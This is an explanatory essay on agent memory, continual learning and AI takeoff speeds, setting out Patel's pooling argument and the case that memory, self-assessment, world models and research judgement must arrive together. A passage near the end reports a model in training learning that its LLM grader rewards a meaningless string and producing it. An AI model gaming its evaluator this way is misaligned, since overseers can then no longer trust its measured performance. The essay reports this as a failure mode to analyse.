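# Would Solving Agent Memory Cause a Fast AI Takeoff, and What Else Would Have to Arrive With It?

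## What agent memory and takeoff mean

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet and seeing the result of each step before taking the next. Agent memory is any means by which an agent keeps what it learned in one task and uses it in later ones. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Today's agents learn little that lasts from their work. Some forecasters expect AI capability to grow very rapidly once developers fix this, while others expect much less from memory alone. Both sides use "memory", "solved" and "fast" in several senses, and a good part of the dispute depends on which sense a speaker means.

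### How an agent works and why it forgets

Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. What the model learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A much simpler program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model instructions and a task, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it.

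A model's context is the text it receives on each pass. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into producing the next output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the running transcript of messages and tool calls a session. Even an agent that seems to work around the clock works in many short stretches. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent is asleep most of the time. It wakes when an event arrives, does a task and goes back to sleep, carrying over only the information it saved about what happened.

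Nothing in this loop changes the weights. They stay the same even when a user tells the model it did a good job, as the AI publication Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed. In a short commentary, *What is agent memory?*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) considers continuous training impractical because it takes so much energy and computing power. Updating a model on every user's feedback would also be unsafe, according to Transformer, because people with bad intentions could easily teach it to be racist.

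A model can still improve a good deal within a session. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay that became a reference point in the debate. Patel was writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph, and its first suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the new version, its suggestions improved. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

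### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a company has an agent check its suppliers' invoices every month. In March the agent flags a bill from a freight company because it is higher than the agreed price. A clerk explains that the contract lets this supplier add a fuel surcharge of up to 4%. That lesson could go in three places.

It begins in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. For the rest of the March session, the agent has the clerk's explanation in front of it and passes the other freight bills correctly. Transformer counts several models with room for one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Long jobs still overflow these windows, and the agent must then drop something or replace old material with a summary. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, explain that this is hard because an early detail may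 turn out to matter only several searches later, so any rule about what to keep is a guess. They add that models do not reliably use everything in the window even when it all fits. The invoice agent has a simpler problem, which is that its April session starts without the clerk's explanation, so it flags the surcharge again.

External memory gets around this without changing the model. It consists of notes, files or databases that the agent writes and later reads. Before the March session closes, the agent writes "freight supplier: fuel surcharge up to 4% is allowed" in a file, and in April it opens the file. Products of this kind are already on the market, including Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets the customer decide where and how to store the data. This works only if the agent wrote down the right thing in March and finds the note in April. If the supplier negotiates a new contract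 in June, the note becomes wrong, and the agent will go on following it until something prompts a correction. The underlying difficulty, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), is that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's remedy is a process it calls dreaming, in which the model reviews its records to organise and correct its notes.

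Notes don't change the model that reads them. An agent that made a mistake in March may have better notes in April, but it is still running the same model. Downes thinks human memory differs on this point because in a person "the model is the memory", and the only separate system for writing things down and reading them back is outside the head, in sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks.

The remaining place to store what the clerk teaches is the model's weights. The company or the model's developer could collect the clerk's corrections and train the model on them. April's model would then handle surcharges properly without a note. It might also learn things that nobody would think to write in a file, such as what a bill that deserves a phone call generally looks like. But a lesson in the weights is harder to inspect than a line in a file, and harder to remove when the contract changes.

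Training on new material also tends to damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so adjusting them for a new lesson also changes ones that old skills depend on. An agent trained heavily on surcharges might get worse at catching duplicate invoices. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer, it persists in large language models and may be worse in the larger ones. Mixing old material in with the new reduces the forgetting.

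Some methods fall between keeping notes and fully retraining the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which works for modest updates but not for large changes of skill. Google's Titans design adds a small module that adjusts its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. The boundary between external memory and weights is therefore less sharp than the invoice example suggests, though most memory products today just store files and notes.

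### Two meanings of "solved"

In everyday use, agent memory is storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions across separate sessions, as the trade journalist Luis Rijo defines it in *Agent memory* (2026). Anthropic uses the term similarly. According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic includes knowledge that Claude gets from experience and keeps between sessions, but excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation and the summaries that make room in a full context window. In this weak sense, developers have solved memory when the invoice agent reliably recalls the fuel surcharge in April.

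Patel set a much higher standard. Six months after being hired, an AI video editor would have to understand the employer's preferences, the channel and its audience as deeply as a human editor would. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would reach that standard for any white-collar job by 2032. This ability is called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier skills. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that such a system would have to gather its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. The invoice agent would meet this strong definition if by September it knew which discrepancies matter, caught kinds of error that nobody had pointed out to it, and still did everything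 else as well as it had in March.

An agent can pass the weak test and fail the strong one. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, notes that an agent might complete 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. Lorica proposes comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and the need for human help when familiar tasks recur. If the two agents perform equally well, the memory isn't helping, however many facts it holds.

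Forecasts that seem to clash often rest on different tests. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. This may be compatible with Patel's forecast of 2032, because a "satisfying" solution may require much less than six months of growth in a job. In a session at its 2026 developer conference in San Francisco, Anthropic (2026) presented memory and dreaming as turning its agents into "self-learning systems". Someone who accepts that description could count Douglas's prediction as correct, but that evidence alone would not meet Patel's test.

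In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected that labs would probably release something called continual learning within a year and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years after that. Patel compared this with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful this could be, and developers are still improving it.

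This confusion matters most when people draw conclusions about takeoff, because the dramatic predictions assume memory in the strong sense. People who argue from "agents now have memory" to "takeoff is close" have usually changed what they mean by "memory" partway through.

Clearer definitions would settle only part of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the RAND research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They concluded that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The same seems true of memory. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter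 Interconnects, objects to Patel's wish to make language models more like people, and expects further scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Liu doubts that even new designs are close. They would still disagree if they shared a definition, because their dispute is about whether present methods can achieve memory in the strong sense at all.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

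In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* presents this scale alongside a later one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that people rarely say exactly what would count as a takeoff.

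Christiano's measure avoids the problem by using world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. At 3% growth a year, output takes a little over 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again by the end of 2035. Christiano would call that slow, although the world economy would have quadrupled in five years.

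*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases the measure on the argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the economy. AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to this pattern, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this measure. The records for the earlier case, around the start of agriculture, are sparse.

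So the same events can rank differently on the two scales. A two-year passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. On Christiano's, the ranking would depend on whether earlier, weaker systems had spread widely enough to double world output first. An AI that stays inside a laboratory adds little to output, however capable it is. In arguments about memory, "fast takeoff" generally means one too quick for governments and other institutions to respond. That could describe a week or a couple of years, so the term is of little use without a stated length of time.

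### Jumps, fast growth and one-time gains

Speed is also separate from suddenness. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reserves "discontinuous" for a sudden jump in AI's capability or in the rate at which that capability grows. Growth can be extremely fast without such a jump if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. Its example is a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

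A one-time gain raises the level of ability without changing the later rate of growth. It may arrive suddenly or over several years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures a sudden gain by how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same improvement. If ability normally multiplies by a factor *g* each year, a one-time gain that multiplies it by *m* is worth log *m* / log *g* years. For example, if ability doubles annually, a fourfold gain puts AI permanently two years ahead of the old trend.

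The invented figures below show how differently these cases develop. In all of them ability starts at 1 and doubles in the first year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-time fourfold gain during year 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Sudden jump in the rate: quadruples every year from year 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
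| Steady acceleration: the yearly multiple itself grows by half each year | 1 | 2 | 6 | 27 | 182 |

In year 2 the one-time gain looks the most dramatic, but by year 4 both cases where growth itself sped up have overtaken it. So if agents became much more capable after getting better memory, it would take some time to tell whether a takeoff had begun.

The pattern to expect depends partly on what kind of component memory is. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns with nuclear weapons. Guns improved through many separate inventions, each useful without the rest, and overall progress looked smooth. A fission bomb does nothing until every necessary part is in place, so the last part appears to produce the whole effect. Memory could be one of many separately useful improvements, the last necessary part, or one of several necessary parts still missing.

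### The two positions

On one view, agents already have most of what a capable worker needs, and their main limitation is that they can't learn on the job. Once they can learn in the strong sense, copies working across the economy will pool their lessons, and AI could quickly become superhuman without any further breakthrough.

On the other view, memory preserves whatever an agent learns, but an agent that cannot judge its own work, predict the results of its actions or choose good research questions will learn little worth preserving. A fast takeoff would need those abilities as well as memory, working together in a loop where AI systems improve AI systems.

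## The argument that memory alone would start a takeoff

Patel made the best-known case for a takeoff driven by memory in June 2025, in the same essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that set the video-editor standard. Most of the essay explains why Patel expected AI to change the economy more slowly than many of the podcast's guests did. But he also expected the missing ability to have an enormous effect once somebody supplied it. The reasoning runs as follows:

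1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn on the job, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. AI models do not learn on the job.
3. Copies of a model that did learn could pool their lessons, which people cannot do.
4. Such a model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and might soon amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms any further.

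"Learn" has the strong sense throughout. An agent that looks up the fuel surcharge in a file would not qualify.

Patel calls the outcome a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Most writing about takeoff concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone accelerates AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. The decisive events in that scenario happen inside a laboratory, and the pace depends on how much AI systems add to research. Patel's version would happen in offices and shops, at a pace set by how many copies are at work and how quickly each one learns its job. Some of that learning can't go faster than the work itself. An agent that manages a six-month project has to wait six months to find out how it went, even if a thousand other projects are running at the same time. Outsiders would also see more of this kind of explosion, because agents that learn in the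 economy add to output as they go. Even a quick one might therefore count as slow on Christiano's scale.

Patel didn't think cautious managers would delay it for long. He pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms hire people all the time, even though they often can't tell in advance whether a new employee will turn out badly. A copy of an AI worker that had already done well would carry much less of that risk, and could read a company's messages and files in minutes. In his view, companies were making little use of AI in 2025 because the models weren't good enough.

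### How much of a worker's value comes from learning?

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel asks the reader to imagine a teacher who instead gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions. Patel thinks nobody would learn the saxophone this way, and that people who keep rewriting a model's prompt are in the same position as the teacher.

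*Thoughts on AI progress* illustrates the economic side of the argument with an anecdote. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training effort, and any job includes many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. A person learns them from a brief explanation and some practice, without anyone having to build a training process for each.

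In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the saxophone comparison is fair. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of guidance, build tools for the task, and send in exactly the same student in the same state of mind as often as necessary. He is confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that has a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. For Patel's trouble with essays, he suggests starting each session with a collection of earlier corrections. Mowshowitz also reprints a reply to Patel from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that some extra training on examples, mixed with a little reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), would solve the podcast chores too, and that developers just hadn't turned it into an easy feature.

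These are good answers for one user with one well-understood task. They are weaker against the macrophage example, where somebody would have to build a workaround for every small task in every laboratory. Mowshowitz raises a more central point when he questions how much work is like that. He thinks most white-collar hours go into fairly standard tasks that don't build up subtle knowledge in the person doing them. He also cites an estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little less than half of the learning done on the job. The estimate is a guess, but if it is about right, more than half of human learning happens in schools and training courses, which roughly correspond to the training a model gets before release.

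So "mainly" is a strong word in Patel's opening premise. He supported it by predicting that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even then, developers could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each one. Progress did not stop, so neither claim can be tested.

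### How copies would pool their lessons

Learning on the job would make an AI system about as useful as a good employee. Patel argues that pooling what many copies learn would then lead to superintelligence. When a person becomes a skilled accountant, the next trainee still has to start from scratch. But copies of a model all have the same weights, so whatever one copy learns could in principle be passed to the others.

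*Thoughts on AI progress* includes a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge about how this might work. Agents do their jobs and bring what they have learned back to a central model, which learns from it in batches through distillation, or training on the agents' output. The agents could be specialists, each with a common "cognitive core" (a phrase of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy) and the knowledge its job requires.

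This would help the invoice agent with some lessons but not others. Suppose ten thousand companies use the agent. The rule about a 4% fuel surcharge is useful to only one of them, and that company may not want its competitors to learn its contract terms. But after seeing thousands of freight bills, the agents might work out that a sudden increase usually comes from something in the contract and seldom from fraud, which would help every company.

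To show that learning on the job matters, Patel stresses knowledge specific to one workplace, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, but pooling what copies learn is useful for knowledge that applies in other workplaces. An agent could share only its general lessons. Still, the more a job depends on local knowledge, the less a million copies can gain from each other, and nobody has measured how much of the knowledge is local and how much is general. Perhaps the most valuable thing to share would be skill at settling into a new workplace, since that skill is useful even where the facts of the workplace differ.

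Pooling experience might also make up for slow learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress* imagines AI agents that need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. If 20,000 copies gathered experience at a human pace and their lessons added up perfectly, they would collect 1,000 years of experience in about 18 days, enough to learn what a person learns about a job in a year. The commenter says this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same would apply to anything that is rare or takes years to play out.

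### Memory as a way to gain other abilities

Some people reach Patel's conclusion by a different argument, that memory would let an agent fix its other weaknesses. An agent might plan badly, lose sight of its goal or give up too early. People start out with these faults too, and improve over years of making mistakes. An agent that learned from experience could do the same, so developers would not have to invent a separate remedy for each weakness. If that is right, the things today's agents can't do are no argument against a fast takeoff, since agents that could learn would overcome many of them.

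Something like this has happened in a narrow field. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and reached a superhuman level in each within a day of playing against itself. But the rules of a game determine who won, and AlphaZero could play millions of games. An agent that is bad at planning a product launch gets one ambiguous result after several months. It may draw the wrong lesson, and with a good memory it will keep that lesson. So memory can fill a gap in ability by itself only where the agent gets clear and fairly prompt feedback.

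A further argument is that weak memory could lead to strong memory through a series of improvements. Longer context windows and better notes look harmless and don't give an agent deep new skills, but customers will pay for each improvement, which gives developers a reason to make the next one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes such a series in a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz also reprints. In the scenario, developers give their model an extra round of training every week, and later every day, using more and more data from real work. A more elegant method eventually replaces the clumsy early one.

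It is hard to say whether the early steps lead to the later ones. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it before changing anything. This is a sensible fix for weak memory, and programmers have long done the same for each other. But it works because the reason fits in a sentence, and better notes may not help an agent learn what an experienced editor knows about an audience, much of which can't be written down so briefly.

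If strong memory arrives through a series of products, institutions will get some warning. Patel likewise expected the public to see a broken early version long before a system that learns like a person, because companies have a strong incentive to release what they have.

### The comparison with human culture

Human brains have changed little over the past few tens of thousands of years, but human abilities have grown enormously because people accumulated knowledge. They taught each other what they had found out, and later wrote it down, so each generation could begin where the last one stopped. People who expect a great deal from memory compare today's agents, which forget what they learn, to humans before culture. If agents could keep and share their discoveries, they might progress as humans did, but at the speed of computers.

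The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that this history is a poor guide to AI. In Pope's account, evolution changes the genome slowly over generations, while the brain learns enormously faster, over a lifetime. The genome cannot store what the brain learns, so for most of the past nearly all of that learning was lost when a person died. Human progress sped up abruptly because culture let people pass their learning on. AI training, unlike evolution, directly adjusts the weights that store what a model learns, so there is no comparable loss for a new invention to prevent.

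Agents do lose what they learn in each session, which supports the memory argument, but this is a small loss compared with what they already know. Before culture, people learned most of what they knew within their own lifetimes. Today's models get nearly everything they know from training, which includes a large part of human culture in written form, and they pick up little in a session by comparison. Saving it would therefore add little at first. It could add much more later, if agents come to do most of the world's work and meet problems that nobody has written about. The human case shows that accumulated knowledge can transform what a fixed brain can do, but it gives no reason to expect the same sudden leap when agents begin to accumulate knowledge.

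### How many lifetimes fit in a training run

Greenblatt's reply to Patel makes the case for speed more precise with a short calculation about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. People are very sample-efficient. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in dozens of hours. AI models generally need far more practice than people to master a new skill.

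Greenblatt estimates that the brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime of learning. An operation here is one simple sum or multiplication. Spread over 30 years, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second. Now suppose somebody builds an AI system that learns as much from each example as a person does, at the same computing cost, and trains it with 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 330

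The system would have accumulated about 330 human lifetimes of learning in a single mind. Greenblatt presumes it would be very superhuman. It would also reach that level almost immediately, because developers already have the chips.

Developers can already carry out training runs of this size, but many leading models take less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also quotes the article as saying that many took "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replies there that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

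The highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. That is close to the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt said in 2025 he expected to see soon. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI, and Kaplan says outside estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

Nobody knows how many operations correspond to the work of a brain, and serious estimates differ by several powers of ten. The table shows how the result changes if a lifetime of learning takes 100 times as much computing as Greenblatt assumes.

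| Training run | Lifetimes, at 3 × 10²³ operations each | Lifetimes, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (more than most 2026 Claude models) | about 330 | about 3 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | about 3,100 | about 31 |

A person with three lifetimes of learning would be a remarkable polymath, but three hundred lifetimes' worth would have no human parallel. The calculation supports a very fast takeoff only if the lower figure for the brain is roughly right.

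Greenblatt himself does not expect this to happen. Given the calculation, it is hard to see how an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same amount of computing, could be only about as capable as a person, because existing chips would immediately take it past that level. He concludes that AI systems will probably either learn less from each example than people do or need more computing to process it. The two shortfalls multiply. A system that learned a tenth as much from each example and used ten times as much computing on it would get 3.3 lifetimes out of a run of 10²⁶ operations instead of 330. Greenblatt expects developers to make up for poor efficiency in other ways, such as building practice environments for their models, or spending heavily to learn something once and then deploying the result many times.

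Besides the computing power for 330 lifetimes of learning, a system would need 330 lifetimes of material to learn from. Books and recordings can supply a good part of that, but most of what a video editor or an auditor learns at work is not written down. To learn it, the system would need copies in real jobs and a way to combine what they learn. The argument therefore still depends on pooling, even with this calculation.

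It also leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped how a baby's brain learns. Developers who want human sample efficiency have to discover some equivalent of that inheritance, and the number of operations in a lifetime can't be used to estimate how long that will take.

### Patel's own limits on the argument

By December 2025 Patel had qualified the June argument, though people who repeat it tend to leave the qualifications out. He still expected gradual progress, and from this he now concluded that rivals could catch up. A company that suddenly had complete continual learning would win outright, he argued, but the capability will more likely begin as a partial success in one company's product. Rivals will then be able to try the product, work out roughly how it works, and release a slightly better version.

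Patel's evidence is that earlier advantages of this sort didn't last. People had expected the company with the most chatbot users, or the best machine-generated training data, to pull away from the others. Instead the leading companies kept overtaking each other every month or so. Patel isn't sure why, and suggests poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering. This is only partly reassuring about memory, because a rival that copies the method still lacks the experience that the leader's agents have gathered, which may be harder to copy than an algorithm. And although fast copying limits how far one company can get ahead, the whole field might well move faster with five companies' learning agents in the economy than with one's.

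Diminishing returns are a more serious limit on speed. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, Patel writes, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies. He gives no figures, so the exponent in the following illustration is invented. Suppose the total gain grows with the number of copies raised to the power 0.3:

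gain = (number of copies)^0.3

Then 1,000 copies gain about 8 times as much as a single copy, and a million copies about 63 times as much. Doubling the gain takes about ten times as many copies. Better agents would attract more customers, which would put more copies to work and produce more learning. But at this exponent the loop would slow down unless the number of copies grew at least tenfold each time the amount they had learned doubled, and every copy needs chips to run on.

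The result depends on the exponent, which probably varies from job to job. Consulting problems repeat, but in scientific research one odd result noticed by a single copy can matter more than everything the others saw, so even the millionth copy might contribute something. Patel's example also puts all the copies in one occupation. What a thousand copies learned in a thousand different occupations would overlap much less, so diminishing returns are a weaker objection to a system that learns every job than to one that keeps getting better at a particular job.

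### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends mostly on pooling. Without it, strong memory would produce a large supply of capable AI employees, each learning one job at about the pace of a person. That would matter a great deal to the economy, but would not by itself take AI far beyond human ability. Patel's conclusion that AI would become superhuman "rapidly" also depends on how much computing and experience each lesson takes. Even with pooling, the process could take weeks or many years.

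The first premise, that people are useful mainly because they learn on the job, matters less to the argument than its position suggests. If learning accounted for only half of a worker's value, a system that learned every job would still be extraordinary. The best-supported premise is that models don't learn on the job, in the strong sense. Patel still held it in November 2026, when he remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. By then, though, he expected superintelligence to come through automated AI research, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

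The argument's most important premises are untested. Nobody has built an agent that learns in the strong sense, so nobody has seen thousands of copies merge months of experience from different jobs into one model without damaging what it already knew. Nobody knows what such learning would cost, or how quickly the returns to extra copies would fall. Patel's last step, that all this could happen without further algorithmic progress, also depends on the copies being able to tell good lessons from bad ones.

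## The argument that several abilities must arrive together

Some people expect less from memory than Patel does. They think telling good lessons from bad ones is only one of several abilities that AI systems still lack, and that each of these depends on some of the others. If they are right, an agent that gained only memory would improve for a while, until another missing ability limited it.

### What researchers think is missing

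Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that AI systems still lacked "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory". Hierarchical planning means dividing a large task into smaller ones, then dividing those again. Hassabis also wanted systems to be more consistent and able to come up with new ideas. A system could already play Go at world-champion level, but he doubted that one could have invented the game. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has for years listed four missing abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

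The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that if language models had a disappointing economic impact, poor reliability would be the reason. Transformer reports that in late 2025 he agreed with Patel that continual learning was missing, and that he also thought models generalise much worse than people. Karpathy expects that making agents work properly will take about a decade. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy finds agents short of both intelligence and context, and thinks further progress needs improvements "across the board".

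Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, name three things AI systems can't do: keep learning while in use, form their own abstractions, and learn a model of the world and then plan with it. They describe these gaps in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

All these accounts mention some form of memory alongside other abilities. Patel also expected that continual learning would not be enough by itself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagined that by 2030 labs would have made significant progress on it and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would then conclude that something else was missing. General understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning had each looked like enough for AGI before developers achieved them.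 Needing several abilities doesn't necessarily put AGI far off, and Hassabis thought it was probably three to five years away.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the gaps by scoring models on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

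Memory was GPT-5's largest gap, but the model also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. It also failed a test of adaptation, which requires working out an unstated rule when told only whether each answer is right. A system with those weaknesses would have trouble deciding what to remember.

The memory questions are fairly easy for a person, such as summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday or recalling an address from earlier in the day. They test memory in the weak sense, and an agent with a well-kept notes file could answer many of them. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards long context windows and retrieval from files as ways of faking persistence. A high score from a newer model would therefore be poor evidence of continual learning. In August 2026 the project's website still gave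 scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models are much better at several of the ten abilities.

### How the abilities depend on one another

Several abilities could be missing without having much to do with each other. The case for their arriving together rests on these dependencies:

| Ability | What it depends on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Self-assessment: telling whether one's own work succeeded | The agent stores its mistakes |
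| Memory | Generalisation: applying a lesson to new cases | Each lesson helps only where the agent learned it |
| Memory | A world model: predicting what will happen, including the results of one's own actions | The agent credits a success to the wrong cause |
| World model | Memory | Predictions go out of date |
| Self-improvement | Research judgement, as well as coding | The agent quickly runs experiments that weren't worth running |

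Suppose the invoice agent approves a bill that charges twice for one delivery. Nobody notices, and the agent records that such bills are fine. The better its memory, the more reliably it repeats the error. Qu Ao, a researcher who builds self-improving agents, describes this risk in an interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026). He warns that an agent can learn from bad experience or mistake a lucky success for a general rule.

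How serious this is depends on the task. Qu starts with GPU kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. An agent that rewrites one can time the new version to see whether it is faster. Decisions about running a company are harder to judge. In CEO Bench, a simulated business, an agent has to wait to find out whether a decision was good, and Qu found that some agents whose models never updated drove the company into bankruptcy. Writing style is in some ways even harder to judge, because readers disagree about what is good. So an agent could safely teach itself chip programming well before it could teach itself to manage people.

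In the reply to Patel that Mowshowitz reprints, Greenblatt adds that self-assessment has to stay accurate even when the agent is trying hard to score well on it. Karpathy describes how this can fail when developers use one language model to grade another for long enough. The model in training may discover that the grader gives high marks to a meaningless string such as "dhdhdhdh", and start producing it. Greenblatt sees AI's weaker self-assessment as a difference of degree from people's, and says it is improving.

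Fixed weights give today's models some protection against learning bad lessons. Sutton asks of any system that stores knowledge, "what keeps the knowledge in it correct?" For a language model, people do, by correcting it during training and then freezing its weights. An agent that keeps learning after release loses that protection and needs a replacement.

A correct lesson is more useful the more widely it generalises. The clerk's explanation of the fuel surcharge might teach the agent only about one supplier, or it might teach it to check the contract before flagging any unexpected charge. Qu ran into a related problem when training models on their own solutions. If a model fails with A and B and then succeeds with C, training it only on C can damage its reasoning. It learns the answer but not why A and B failed, which is the part most likely to help with a different problem.

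World models and memory depend on each other. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet, replacing a method that had worked for 20 years. A system with fixed weights can't relearn like this, so its predictions get steadily worse as the world changes.

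In the other direction, an agent needs a world model to learn the right thing from what it remembers. Suppose disputes with the freight company fall by half in June. The agent's new note about surcharges may have caused the drop, or the freight company may have fixed its billing software. To tell which, the agent has to estimate what would have happened without the note.

This circular dependence needn't block progress. A slightly better memory improves the world model, which makes it easier to pick out lessons worth remembering, so the two could improve together from a modest start. Sutton's research plan puts continual learning second of twelve steps because he thinks it "unlocks everything else", including a world model that stays up to date. His view gives some support to both sides, since several abilities are missing but memory may be the one to work on first.

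The last row of the table concerns recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Coding is the part that has advanced fastest. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But somebody still has to decide which experiments to run. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes how researchers in China divide self-improvement into five levels, with people directing most of the development at the lower ones.

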